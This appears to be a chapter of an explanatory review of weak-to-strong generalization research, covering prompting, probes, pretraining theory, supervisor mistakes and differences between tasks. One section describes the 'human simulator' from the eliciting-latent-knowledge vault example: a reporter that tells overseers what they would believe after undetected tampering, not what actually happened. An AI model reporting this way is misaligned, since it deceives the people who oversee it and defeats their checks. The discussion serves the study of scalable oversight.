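If a model's knowledge is easy to reach, a clear instruction might draw it out without fine-tuning. Burns and colleagues tested this by writing a short instruction for each of seven language tasks: CosmosQA, QuAIL, SciQ, Social IQa and three parts of ETHICS. For SciQ, they told the model to expect a science question and an answer, and to respond with 1 if the answer was correct and 0 otherwise.

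The researchers prompted the models with no examples, with five correctly labeled examples, and with five examples labeled by a weak supervisor. Most models did poorly with no examples or with five correct ones, but accuracy rose sharply among the largest. On many tasks, giving those models five correct examples worked about as well as fine-tuning them on ground-truth labels.

Students did worse when prompted with weak labels than with correct ones, and labels from better supervisors helped more. But for the largest students, prompting with five weak labels was competitive with plain fine-tuning on weak labels and sometimes beat it. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss still generally did better than prompting.

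Five yes-or-no labels contain very little information, and if the supervisor is right 65% of the time, the chance that all five are correct is only about 12%. The largest students must therefore have already known nearly everything they needed for many of these tasks, and the prompt only had to show them which task to do. The written instruction also helped show this, because it described the task correctly no matter how bad the labels were.

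This makes the plain fine-tuning results look less impressive. On these seven tasks, training the largest students on a full set of weak labels gave little or no advantage over prompting them with five. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss did better than prompting, so prompting hadn't brought out everything the students knew.

Burns and colleagues suspect that leakage helps prompting more than it helps fine-tuning. A prompted base model predicts how similar human text might continue, so prompting works best if the training data includes people doing the task. Fine-tuning rewards any output that matches the labels, wherever the model's knowledge came from. The researchers hadn't tested this conjecture, but it was one of their reasons for focusing on fine-tuning.

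### Reading answers from the model's activity

A linear probe is another way to find out what a model knows. As a model processes a question, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of these numbers and turns it into a probability:

probability of "yes" = sigmoid(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

The h values are the activations, and training changes only the weights w and the constant b. If the probe is accurate, the model must already represent the answer in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

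Burns and colleagues trained probes on the final layer's activations for some of the language tasks. These are the average accuracies:

| Method | Labels used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the untuned model | Ground truth | 72% |
| Fine-tuning, then a probe | Weak labels, then ground truth | 78% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | Ground truth | 82% |

Guessing would score 50%, so a weighted sum of the untuned model's activations already gets about two-thirds of the way to the result of full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on weak labels before adding the probe closes 60% of the remaining gap:

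(78 − 72) ÷ (82 − 72) = 0.6

Training on imperfect labels therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the student's activations. The combination also noticeably beat plain fine-tuning on weak labels, so the student's activations contained better information than its answers reflected.

The 60% isn't a PGR, however, because the probe was trained on ground-truth labels, so a developer with only weak labels couldn't build it. Burns and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on weak labels first, then searching the activations with a method that needs no ground-truth labels.

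In separate experiments, the researchers kept the weights of both supervisor and student frozen and trained only probes. The students still outperformed their supervisors in much the same pattern as with fine-tuning, though fine-tuning gave better results. Since training couldn't change these students' internal representations, their advantage must have come largely from pretraining.

### A student that had never seen labels

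Burns and colleagues used photographs to test the effect without leakage. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were two newer networks pretrained with DINO, which trains a network on unlabeled images to give matching outputs for different crops of the same picture. Such a network may learn to represent terriers differently from spaniels, but it has never seen the name of either category and cannot be prompted with a question.

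AlexNet labeled photos from ImageNet's validation set. The researchers trained linear probes on the DINO networks using 40,000 of these labels, then tested the probes on another 10,000 photos. For the strong ceiling, they trained probes on the correct labels instead.

| DINO network | Supervisor | Student | Strong ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 4.1 ÷ 7.1 ≈ 58% |
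| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 ÷ 18.3 ≈ 42% |

The standard error of each score is about half a point, so both students clearly beat AlexNet. ViT-B/8 was the more accurate student but had the lower PGR, because its ceiling was 11 points higher.

The experiment shows that a student can outperform its supervisor without having seen anyone do the task, and that the effect isn't limited to language. It doesn't measure how much leakage raised the scores on the language tasks.

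Photographs may also be an easy case. Pictures of the same kind of object tend to look alike, so a network that represents visual similarity already groups them roughly by label. But a model may not, by itself, group programs by whether they are safe to run. DINO's developers also pretrained it on ImageNet photos, which people had collected by category, so human choices shaped the data even without the labels. Burns and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and leave a more systematic study to future work.

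### Pretraining as a head start

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical model and hundreds of partly pretrained language models to study what pretraining contributes.

In the mathematical model, each example x is a list of d random numbers, and the correct answer depends only on x's component along one direction, v*. The supervisor uses a direction that differs somewhat from v*, and the student has to get close to v* using the supervisor's answers. The examples vary more along one direction, which stands for the main concept in the pretraining data. Pretraining finds that direction with principal component analysis. If it is close to v*, the student gets a head start.

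Yao and colleagues show that without a head start, the student learns essentially nothing, even from correct labels. When d is large, a random starting direction is almost perpendicular to v*, and the training signal there is too faint to overcome the noise. They then prove that there is a region around v* where a student can train on weak labels without drifting away. After some number of steps, its expected squared distance from v* is at most about

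c × D₀ + (1 − c) × D∞

D₀ is the largest possible squared distance within the region. D∞ is a lower level of error that depends on the size of the training steps and the supervisor's bias. The fraction c starts at 1 and shrinks with training, so the upper bound on the student's error falls from D₀ toward D∞ but never reaches zero.

The proof assumes that the concept is hard to learn from scratch, that the supervisor's bias is limited and that the training steps are small. It also assumes that the main direction in the pretraining data is strong enough to detect and close enough to v*. That last assumption matters most here, because it is uncertain whether pretraining points superhuman models toward the right answer.

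The guarantee also can't show that the student outperforms a supervisor whose direction lies inside the region, because the paper's inequalities then imply that D∞ is at least twice the supervisor's squared distance from v*. It can show this only when the supervisor lies outside the region, and in that case the student was already closer to v* than the supervisor before it saw any weak labels. In the simulations, however, a student that started out worse than its supervisor overtook it when the step size was suitable, although very long training pulled students back toward the supervisor's level.

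In their language-model experiments, Yao and colleagues tested 154 checkpoints (copies saved at different points in pretraining) of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. The supervisors had one billion parameters. Each student trained on 4,000 weakly labeled comparisons of answers, judged for either helpfulness or harmlessness.

Students built on the earliest checkpoints failed to beat their supervisors. Students built on later checkpoints did better, until performance leveled off and fluctuated. On the helpfulness data, the students that failed were those built on roughly the first 15 Pythia checkpoints. Those checkpoints cover only about the first 3% of pretraining, because Pythia's developers saved checkpoints much more often early in training.

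A model with almost no pretraining can't learn to judge answers from 4,000 examples, which is unsurprising, and it would probably struggle with correct labels too. The experiment still shows that the effect depends on pretraining in models of this size. It can't separate leakage from other kinds of knowledge, because models get both from the same text.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether a linear probe trained on ground truth could predict how well a checkpoint would do as a student. The table compares the probe with evaluation loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. R² is the share of the variation in student accuracy that each measure accounts for.

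| Models and data | R², probe accuracy | R², evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |

The probe was the better predictor in three of the four cases. However, the paper describes the students themselves as a linear layer on top of a frozen model. If so, the probe and the student differ mainly in the labels they were trained on, so a strong correlation is expected.

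### Gains without pretraining

In theory, a student can beat its supervisor without any pretraining. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyzes two-layer networks with random features, where the student is stronger only because it is wider. In the best case, the student's error shrinks as the square of the supervisor's. Ignoring constants, a supervisor error of 0.1 would correspond to a student error of about 0.01. With other stopping times or more complicated targets, the improvement can be smaller or disappear.

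The student in *From Linear to Nonlinear* has no pretraining either. Besides the early-stopping result for abundant data, the paper proves that this student can improve on its supervisor when data are fairly scarce, even though it overfits its training examples. With too little data, the overfitting becomes harmful.

Yao and colleagues accept results like these but argue that the effect is reliable in large language models because of pretraining. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) fits that view. In one of its mathematical settings, a student whose features are poorly suited to the task never beats a supervisor tuned as well as possible, while a student with better features can.

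Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider a student whose pretraining has narrowed the relevant direction to a small set of s dimensions but has not identified the direction itself. They prove that the student can find it from weak labels using a number of examples that grows roughly as s^1.5, regardless of how many dimensions the full input has. If s is 100 and the input has 10,000 dimensions, s^1.5 is 1,000. The student also keeps what it learned about other tasks, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can make it forget related ones.

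This is a plausible account of how weak labels could draw out latent knowledge. But the proof assumes that the supervisor has already found the direction almost exactly, and it doesn't guarantee that the student will find it more precisely. The theory better explains how a student could learn efficiently from a specialist than how it could surpass one. Awano and Suzuki tested the theory only on synthetic data.

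### Measuring what was there before

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* directly measures what students could do before weak training. Across its 15 language tasks and 12 pairs of open models, the untuned students averaged 75.1%. Their supervisors, which were smaller but fine-tuned on the tasks, averaged 79.2%. Weak training with the confidence loss raised the students to 82.5%, against a ceiling of 86.3%. These averages give a PGR of about 46%, but the students were 25 points above guessing before they saw any weak labels, and training added only 7.4 points.

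Some of that improvement may have come from the supervisors' knowledge. Where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model was right, the trained students answered 71.9% of questions correctly, which suggests they were using their own knowledge. Where the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong, they still answered 42.2% correctly, which the researchers attribute to knowledge passed on by the supervisor. Part of that 42.2% could be chance, though, since two models trained separately on the same task will disagree on some borderline questions.

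Weak labels can't draw out facts that the student never learned. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) shows this limit outside the weak-to-strong setting. The researchers fine-tuned a language model to match terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard catalog of what genes do, with their identifier codes, then tested it on 378 pairs left out of the training. The model almost never gave the right code for the 338 pairs it had shown no sign of knowing before fine-tuning, but did so much more often for the other 40. This is an extreme case because the codes are arbitrary, whereas a model can work out many other answers by reasoning.

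However, a model may have the knowledge even if a prompt fails to elicit it. In their work on unsupervised elicitation, Wen and colleagues found that pretrained Llama models often did no better than guessing on three tasks, even with a carefully optimized prompt. But after being fine-tuned on labels they had produced themselves, the models checked mathematics solutions and spotted common misconceptions as well as models fine-tuned on correct labels.

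Wen and colleagues also tested a task that models do better than people, deciding which of two blog posts a man wrote. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time. The model reached 80% without any outside labels, the same as with correct ones. It did less well when prompted with the annotators' labels. The human figure comes from only 100 test examples, but the difference is large.

People guess badly at this task, so the model can't have learned the skill by copying their guesses. That makes the task a better stand-in for superhuman knowledge than SciQ. But blog posts often reveal who wrote them, so the pretraining text probably contained many correct answers, even if nobody wrote them as answers to this question.

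## Supervisors whose mistakes are easy to copy

Besides pretraining leakage, Burns and colleagues gave one other reason their results might look better than they should, which they called imitation saliency. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, especially if developers keep pretraining them on human writing. A model like that, trained on human judgments, might learn to give the answer a person would give. It would then match its labels closely, including their mistakes, even where it could have given a better answer.

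Pretraining had taught OpenAI's students to predict human text, but not how a small language model gets a science question wrong, so they were less prepared to copy their supervisors' mistakes than human ones. If that made the supervisors' mistakes harder to learn, the performance gap recovered (PGR) in these experiments is too high an estimate for human supervision. Burns and colleagues add that people may also make different kinds of mistakes than small models do.

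### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described this worry before the experiments, using an imaginary vault where an AI operates the sensors and machinery that protect a diamond. The AI includes a model that predicts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people judge the predicted video. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. But to predict that video correctly, the model must have represented the swap or the tampering somewhere.

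Developers could add a component, the reporter, that answers questions about what is happening in the vault. They would train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer and hope that it also answers honestly in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could come out of this training:

- The direct translator puts the model's own picture of the vault into human terms. If the model tracks what is at every position in the room, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports, for example, that it is in a robber's bag.
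- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

When people are right, both reporters give the same answers, so the training data can't distinguish them. Their answers differ only after tampering that people can't detect, when the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe.

Christiano and colleagues mostly discuss labels without mistakes, because even those leave the problem unsolved. Mistakes make the problem worse, because a human simulator reproduces wrong labels and so fits the training data better than a direct translator. OpenAI's students all trained on labels with many mistakes. In EleutherAI's Bayesian terms, they did well only because their prior toward the truth outweighed the evidence for imitation. A superhuman model might also have a strong prior toward imitating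 people, since predicting human text would have been a large part of its pretraining.

Experiments have produced a milder version of this failure. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, gave an eight-billion-parameter Llama model pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one correct and one incorrect. In one version, the prompt also mentioned a character who agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. The researchers tried several ways of drawing out the model's judgment without task labels, and found that performance dropped when an irrelevant feature like this was prominent enough. On a set of political statements, most methods sorted by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy.

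None of the methods was reliable, and combining them helped only partly. However, the experiment didn't use a weak supervisor, whose labels would have contained at least some information about which feature the developer wanted. It shows that truth isn't always the easiest thing to draw out of a model, but it doesn't show how a student would respond to mistaken labels.

### How often the students agreed with their supervisors

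Burns and colleagues measured imitation with student-supervisor agreement, the share of test examples on which student and supervisor give the same answer. With plain fine-tuning, agreement was consistently high on all three kinds of task, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Suppose that on a yes-or-no task the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time, and they agree on 85% of the examples. Those three invented figures determine the rest:

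| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right | 65% | 5% |
| Supervisor wrong | 10% | 20% |

The student repeats two-thirds of its supervisor's mistakes. If its mistakes were independent of the supervisor's, it would repeat only a quarter. Some of the difference may come from hard questions that both models would get wrong anyway, rather than from copying.

Larger students agreed with their supervisors less, and the trend was strongest on examples where the supervisor was wrong. Burns and colleagues found this surprising because the larger students had more capacity to learn the labels, were trained to do so, and weren't stopped early in this analysis. The trend also held when the researchers measured cross-entropy loss instead of accuracy. They suggest that pretrained models have a hard time fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least when fine-tuning data are fairly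 limited. Earlier research on knowledge distillation had similarly found that models often fail to match another model's predictions even when they have enough capacity to do so.

On yes-or-no tasks, though, this is not really a separate finding, because copying fewer of the supervisor's mistakes is the same as being more accurate where the supervisor fails. With more possible answers, the student can make a different mistake from the supervisor's, so the two can differ, as they did in chess under the smallest supervisors.

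The confidence loss, which rewards a student for keeping its own predictions, reduced agreement significantly, mainly because students repeated fewer mistakes. In a few of the settings where it worked best, agreement fell below the student's accuracy, meaning that the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched its supervisor's labels. On a yes-or-no task, this happens exactly when a student corrects more than half of its supervisor's mistakes, and the student in the table corrects only a third.

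This helps the 2023 results, but it may depend on the supervisor being a small language model. Larger models usually predict human text better, so with human supervisors the trend could reverse, and larger students could become better at reproducing human mistakes. OpenAI used no human supervisors, so it didn't test this.

Wen and colleagues used labels from people in their blog-post experiment. Prompting the model with these labels worked worse than using no outside labels, but only 53.8% of the 48 labels in the prompt were correct, barely better than guessing. The model may have imitated the annotators, or it may have learned very little from such poor labels.

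### Mistakes a student can and cannot reproduce

Burns and colleagues also built artificial supervisors whose mistakes were easier or harder to copy. Their simplest experiment used SciQ's science questions. They ran the questions through a medium-sized model and used its activations as features. The students were linear probes that used all of these features, while the supervisors were probes that used only the first few. A student could therefore reproduce any supervisor exactly by giving the extra features no weight.

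Each supervisor trained on about 10,000 correctly labeled examples and then labeled the other 13,000 or so for the student. The students were only slightly more accurate than their supervisors, and they agreed with their supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right. Agreement still didn't reach 100%, probably because the students had limited data and a mild penalty on large weights.

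The researchers then replaced the supervisors' labels with correct labels and flipped a random share of them to match the supervisors' accuracy. This time the students became much more accurate than their labels.

Random mistakes do less harm because the student can't predict them from the question. Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, regardless of the question. If the true answer is "yes", the student minimizes its average loss by giving "yes" a 70% probability, so it still answers correctly. With enough data, it could get every question right while agreeing with only 70% of its labels. When mistakes follow a pattern that the student can represent, the wrong answer minimizes the loss on some questions, and more data only makes the student more confident in it.

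A third version combined the two by adding random mistakes to labels from the supervisor that used 300 features. Students trained on these labels came close to that supervisor's original accuracy, meaning they copied the supervisor's own errors but not the added ones.

### Six sets of labels with the same error rate

In a broader test, Burns and colleagues compared six sets of labels for each dataset. All six had the same share of wrong labels as the weak supervisor. They differed only in which examples had the wrong ones:

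| Source of the labels | Which examples have wrong labels |
|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | Those the small model got wrong |
| Random | A random selection |
| Longest prompt | The longest examples |
| Shortest prompt | The shortest examples |
| Strong ceiling, unsure | Those on which the strong ceiling model was least confident |
| Strong ceiling, sure | Those the strong ceiling model got right with the most confidence |

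The last set is adversarial because its labels are wrong on the examples where the large model is correct and most confident. The researchers could build it only because they had the ground-truth labels.

For a given student and dataset, the supervisor's score and the ceiling are the same in all six cases, so any difference in PGR comes from the student's accuracy. The researchers report that results "can vary wildly" with the kind of mistake, so a supervisor's accuracy alone is not enough to predict what a student will learn from it.

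Agreement between students and labels on three datasets shows that the kind of mistake also affected the course of training. With the weak supervisor's labels, students often improved early and then overfit, as usual. When the longest examples had the wrong labels, students overfit much faster, presumably because length is an easy pattern to learn. With random mistakes, students often kept improving throughout training.

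People could plausibly have a bias related to length. According to *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, AI judges tend to favor wordy answers, and researchers have sometimes found the same biases in human annotators. Random noise, which students overcome easily, is much less like human error. Burns and colleagues point out that choosing convenient mistakes makes good generalization easy to get, but that the mistakes people actually make are what matter for alignment.

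### The supervisor's answer in the prompt

In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to the end of every prompt saying that the writer thought the answer was correct or incorrect, whichever the weak supervisor had predicted, and then asked what the model thought. The student could match the supervisor's labels just by repeating that opinion.

| Training | Average PGR, ordinary tasks | Average PGR, answer in the prompt |
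|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | About 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

With plain fine-tuning, the gain over the supervisor disappeared. The confidence loss did somewhat better, and students made real gains on several tasks. But the uncertainty in the average gain is more than twice the gain itself, so the overall effect could easily be zero.

A likely reason the confidence loss failed on these prompts is its warm-up, the early period when the student's own predictions count for little. During that period, a student could learn to repeat the supervisor's opinion. By the time its own predictions counted for more, they would already match the supervisor's answers, and the loss would reinforce them.

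This test probably exaggerates the danger, because reading an answer is much easier than predicting it. A superhuman model would have to predict what a person would say about each new question, and fine-tuning might or might not teach it to do that. Still, the test shows that the study's best method for language tasks offers little protection once a student has learned an easy way to imitate its supervisor.

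### Why disagreement can produce a gain

Later theoretical work explains why some mistakes carry over and others don't. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a simple relationship for tasks where the answer is a number:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Here, a model's error is the average squared difference between its predictions and the correct answers, and misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06.

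The proof treats each function the student could learn as a point in a region. Training picks the point in the region closest to the supervisor. The proof assumes that the correct function also lies in the region and that the region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The lines from the student to the supervisor and to the correct function then meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the correct function is at least the sum of the other two squared distances, which gives the inequality.

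This fits OpenAI's experiment with nested features. A supervisor that uses a subset of the student's features already lies inside the student's region, so the closest point is the supervisor itself. Misfit is then zero, so the gain guaranteed by the theorem is also zero. Random mistakes mostly lie outside the region, and the student can't reproduce them without memorizing individual examples.

The original theorem doesn't cover classifiers, which OpenAI's probes were, but *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* extends the result to classification with cross-entropy loss. The assumption that the student's region contains the truth, or comes very close to it, is harder to defend. If it fails, a student could disagree with its supervisor and be wrong in a different way. Charikar and colleagues found that the gain matched the misfit almost exactly in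 their own experiments on synthetic and real data.

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) gives the more concrete example of identifying a car's brand from a photograph. The student uses the logo, while the supervisor uses the car's overall design, which is more complicated. The supervisor's mistakes from noise in its training data therefore depend on the design and are almost unrelated to the logo. For the student, these mistakes act like random noise, and their effect shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of features the student needs divided by the number of weakly labeled examples. With 100 features and 10,000 examples, that ratio is 0.01.

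Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive a measure of the overlap between what the student's main features capture and what the supervisor's main features miss. Supervisor errors in this overlap limit the student's performance, and the student copies fewer errors when the overlap is smaller. A student can even fit wrong labels during training without repeating the same kind of mistake on new examples, as long as the mistakes don't line up with its main features.

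The measure can be computed without correct labels, and it correlated strongly with student performance in tests on 150 small models and 52 language models. Developers could use it to choose between AI supervisors. But it requires the internal representations of both student and supervisor, so it can't be used with human supervisors, whose representations nobody can extract.

### Choosing a supervisor by its mistakes

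If students filter out some mistakes and not others, the most accurate supervisor may not be the best one. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) compares two example situations in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. The situations differ only in whether the larger part of that error lies outside what the student can represent. When it does, the student's error is 3. When it doesn't, the student's error is 6, which is worse than the supervisors' own.

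Li and Cai also show that a developer can't always tell from weak labels alone which situation they are in. They construct two cases with the same inputs, supervisors and trained students, so a developer without correct labels couldn't tell the cases apart. Yet training on one of the supervisors lowers the squared error by 3 in one case and raises it by 1 in the other. Some correct labels would settle the question, and Li and Cai calculate how many are needed. Their proofs cover students that respond linearly to their labels, such as linear probes, but not full fine-tuning of a language model.

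The best evidence from language models is the finding in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that students gained more where their mistakes overlapped less with their supervisors' beforehand. The paper measures overlap as

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. Two models that each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right would agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full version also uses the probabilities the models give to each answer.

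The same experiments show that some copying is useful. A student that was right whenever its supervisor or the ceiling model was right would have averaged 89.2%, about three points above the ceiling model alone. A student that ignored its supervisor completely would lose the gain from examples that only the supervisor got right.

However, this measure of similarity doesn't settle the worry about imitation saliency, because it only compares the mistakes two models make in their own answers. A superhuman model could make very few human mistakes itself and still predict them accurately. Its errors would barely overlap with its supervisors', so it would look like an ideal student by this measure, even though it was capable of becoming a human simulator.

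AI models' mistakes also seem to be becoming more alike. The researchers compared 130 language models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of it. If the trend continues, replacing human supervisors with AI ones could mean that student models gain less from supervision and that more mistakes go undetected by both models.

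## Why the results differed between tasks

In OpenAI's experiments, training a large model on a small model's labels brought out much more of the large model's ability on language tasks than on predicting preferences. Chess results depended heavily on the size of the gap between the two models. A different remedy helped on each task. The table shows Burns and colleagues' results, measured by the performance gap recovered (PGR).

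| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGR with plain fine-tuning | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 40% across small gaps | About 10%, almost never above 20% |
| PGR as the student grows | Rises | Falls | Stays roughly level |
| What helped most | Confidence loss | Bootstrapping | Generative fine-tuning |
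| What helped little or not at all | Bootstrapping, most remedies for overfitting | Keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels, unless the labels were very poor | Bootstrapping, confidence loss |

The last two rows partly reflect which methods the team tried on each task. The team reported generative fine-tuning only for preferences, although it thought the idea could apply to every task. EleutherAI counts the confidence loss as ineffective on chess, but part of that loss is impractical for tasks with as many possible answers as chess.

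### Differences in training procedure

The three tests differed in more than their subject matter:

| | Language tasks | Chess puzzles | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak label | A probability | The supervisor's top move | A probability |
| Student's output | Yes or no | A written move | A score for each answer |
| Starting weights of the output layer | Those for "0" and "1" | The model's usual ones | Those for an arbitrary word or word fragment |
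| Passes through the data | Two | Five | One |
| Batch size | 32 | 32 | 220 |
| Early stopping | Yes, using weak labels | No | No |
| Reported result | Median of 22 datasets | One dataset | One mixture of datasets |

These differences most weaken comparisons between chess and the other two tasks. The chess labels didn't include the supervisor's confidence, and the chess students trained on them for five passes without early stopping. On the preference data, students much larger than their supervisors often began to worsen well before the end of a single pass. If the chess students did the same, five passes would have hurt the largest ones most, and the training schedule would explain part of the falling trend in chess PGR.

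The contrast between the language and preference tasks is more reliable. Both tasks used soft labels and a choice between two options, and the preference students had less time to overfit. Stopping their training at the best point would have added only about 5 points of PGR. The different starting weights may also have affected the results, though fine-tuning can correct a poor starting point.

A bigger problem is that the comparison sets one preference task against the median of 22 language datasets, whose results varied widely. In Alibaba's later test with GPT-2 as the supervisor, for example, the student recovered only 4% of the gap on BoolQ. The 10% PGR on the preference task could therefore be a low result within a wide range, rather than a sign that preference tasks differ from language tasks.

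### How readily the student represents the task

Burns and colleagues suspected that weak labels work best when a task is already "salient" to the student, meaning the student represents it prominently. The best evidence comes from the preference task, where generative fine-tuning raised PGR by 10 to 20 points without using data on which answers people had chosen.

Similarly, in later work at Anthropic, one method that Wen and colleagues tested failed on code because the strong model's initial judgments of code were poor. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* suggests why these initial judgments matter so much. After training, students reverted to their original tendencies more often on new questions than on the ones they had trained on, which helps only if those tendencies are good.

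The chess results are harder to explain this way. The large models could already play many of the right moves before fine-tuning, but training on a very weak supervisor's labels lowered some of their scores. A model that represents a task well can therefore still lose some of that ability in training.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* found signs of a similar problem in reward models. The researchers trained students on weak labels, either with plain fine-tuning or with a method that kept their activations close to the pretrained model's. They then froze the students and used correct labels to fit a linear probe to their activations. The probe was more accurate on students trained with the second method, by 4.1 points on HelpSteer3 and 4.9 points on Anthropic Helpful. Plain fine-tuning had therefore left less of the useful information in a form that a linear probe could easily read.

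Salience is also hard to test, because Burns and colleagues had no settled definition and listed finding one as an open problem. Without a separate measure, calling a task salient may only mean that weak labels worked on it. A probe on the untuned student is one possible measure, but OpenAI reported results from such probes for some of the language tasks and not for chess or preferences.

### What kind of mistakes the supervisor makes

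OpenAI's tests with artificial labels showed that two supervisors with the same accuracy can produce very different students, depending on how easy their mistakes are to copy. Preference data may encourage mistakes that are easy to copy. In the public datasets used by *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, the preferred answer was the longer one in 59% of Anthropic Helpful's comparisons, but in only 34% of those in RAIL, a dataset about harmlessness. Always choosing the shorter answer would therefore score about 66% on RAIL. A small model could easily learn to rely on length, and its student could then learn to do the same.

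On OpenAI's preference task, the students don't seem to have simply copied their supervisors. Larger students disagreed with their supervisors more often but gained little accuracy, so they must have been wrong in many of those disagreements.

This fits poorly with theories that derive a student's gain from its disagreement with the supervisor. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* tested one such theory on four language datasets with models from the GPT-2 family, and students had a lower test loss than their supervisor on all four. But the theory assumes that the student can represent something close to the correct answer, which may not hold for preferences. The theory also concerns loss, whereas OpenAI's comparison uses accuracy, and one can improve without the other.

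The mathematical model in *From Linear to Nonlinear* suggests another way tasks could differ. In the model, each example contains easy cues, hard cues or both. In a photograph of a dog, the face might be an easy cue and the tail a hard one. The supervisor can use only easy cues, so it does no better than guessing on examples that have only hard ones. The student learns the hard cues from examples that contain both, because the easy cue usually makes the supervisor's label correct in those examples. It can then correctly answer the examples on which the supervisor was guessing.

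The proof requires mixed examples to be much more common than examples with only hard cues. Many language questions are probably mixed, since a right answer may both repeat words from a passage and follow from its meaning. In chess, a strong move that captures nothing and gives no check may contain no cue that a very weak model can use. This could explain why the smallest supervisors taught the chess students almost nothing, but that is a guess because OpenAI didn't measure such cues in its data.

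### Noise in human preferences

People often disagree about which of two answers is better, so some of the "ground truth" labels in preference data are noisy. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that about 4% of labels are noisy in HelpSteer, 39% in Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, another human preference dataset. Noise lowers the strong ceiling, so it might seem to explain OpenAI's poor result.

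But random noise in the test labels doesn't change PGR on average. Suppose that a random fraction n of the labels are wrong. A model whose true accuracy is a then has

measured accuracy = a(1 − n) + (1 − a)n = n + (1 − 2n)a

The same formula applies to the supervisor, the student and the ceiling. Subtracting one score from another removes the n, and the factor (1 − 2n) cancels in the division. For example, true accuracies of 60%, 75% and 90% give a PGR of 0.5. If 20% of the test labels are wrong, the measured accuracies are 56%, 65% and 74%. The gap between the supervisor and the ceiling shrinks from 30 points to 18, but PGR is still 0.5.

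A smaller gap between weak and strong performance makes PGR less stable. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, PGR with plain fine-tuning ranged from −89% to about 1,000% across 12 combinations of dataset and model family. But instability alone wouldn't explain why OpenAI's PGR on the preference task was consistently low over a wide range of model sizes.

Random errors in the training labels are no better an explanation. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that an eight-billion-parameter reward model trained with random noise in 25% of its labels remained competitive with one trained without added noise. OpenAI's student models also never trained directly on the human labels. Errors in those labels would have affected the supervisor and the ceiling model, and a lower ceiling raises PGR.

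Label noise that follows a pattern is a stronger candidate. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, a Llama ceiling model scored 72.6% on Anthropic Helpful, part of HH-RLHF. If 39% of the labels there were random errors, no model could expect to score above 61%. Either that part is much cleaner than the whole dataset, the 39% estimate is too high, or many of the supposed errors follow patterns that a model can learn. If they follow patterns, the ceiling model could learn the annotators' habits directly from their labels, while a student would have to learn them from the weak supervisor's labels, with little help from pretraining.

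Each preference dataset may have its own standard for a better answer, and OpenAI's mixture could have contained several. Strong models trained on correct labels from one dataset scored on average 5.2 points lower on another than models trained on that other dataset, although the prompts and writing styles also differed. Using weak labels with plain fine-tuning lowered scores by only about 1.2 points more. Differing standards don't easily explain the success of generative fine-tuning, however, since text without rankings contains little information about annotators' habits.

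### Familiarity from pretraining

The language tasks probably resembled questions and answers in the pretraining text, which could explain their high PGR. Prompting results support this, since the largest students often needed only five weakly labeled examples.

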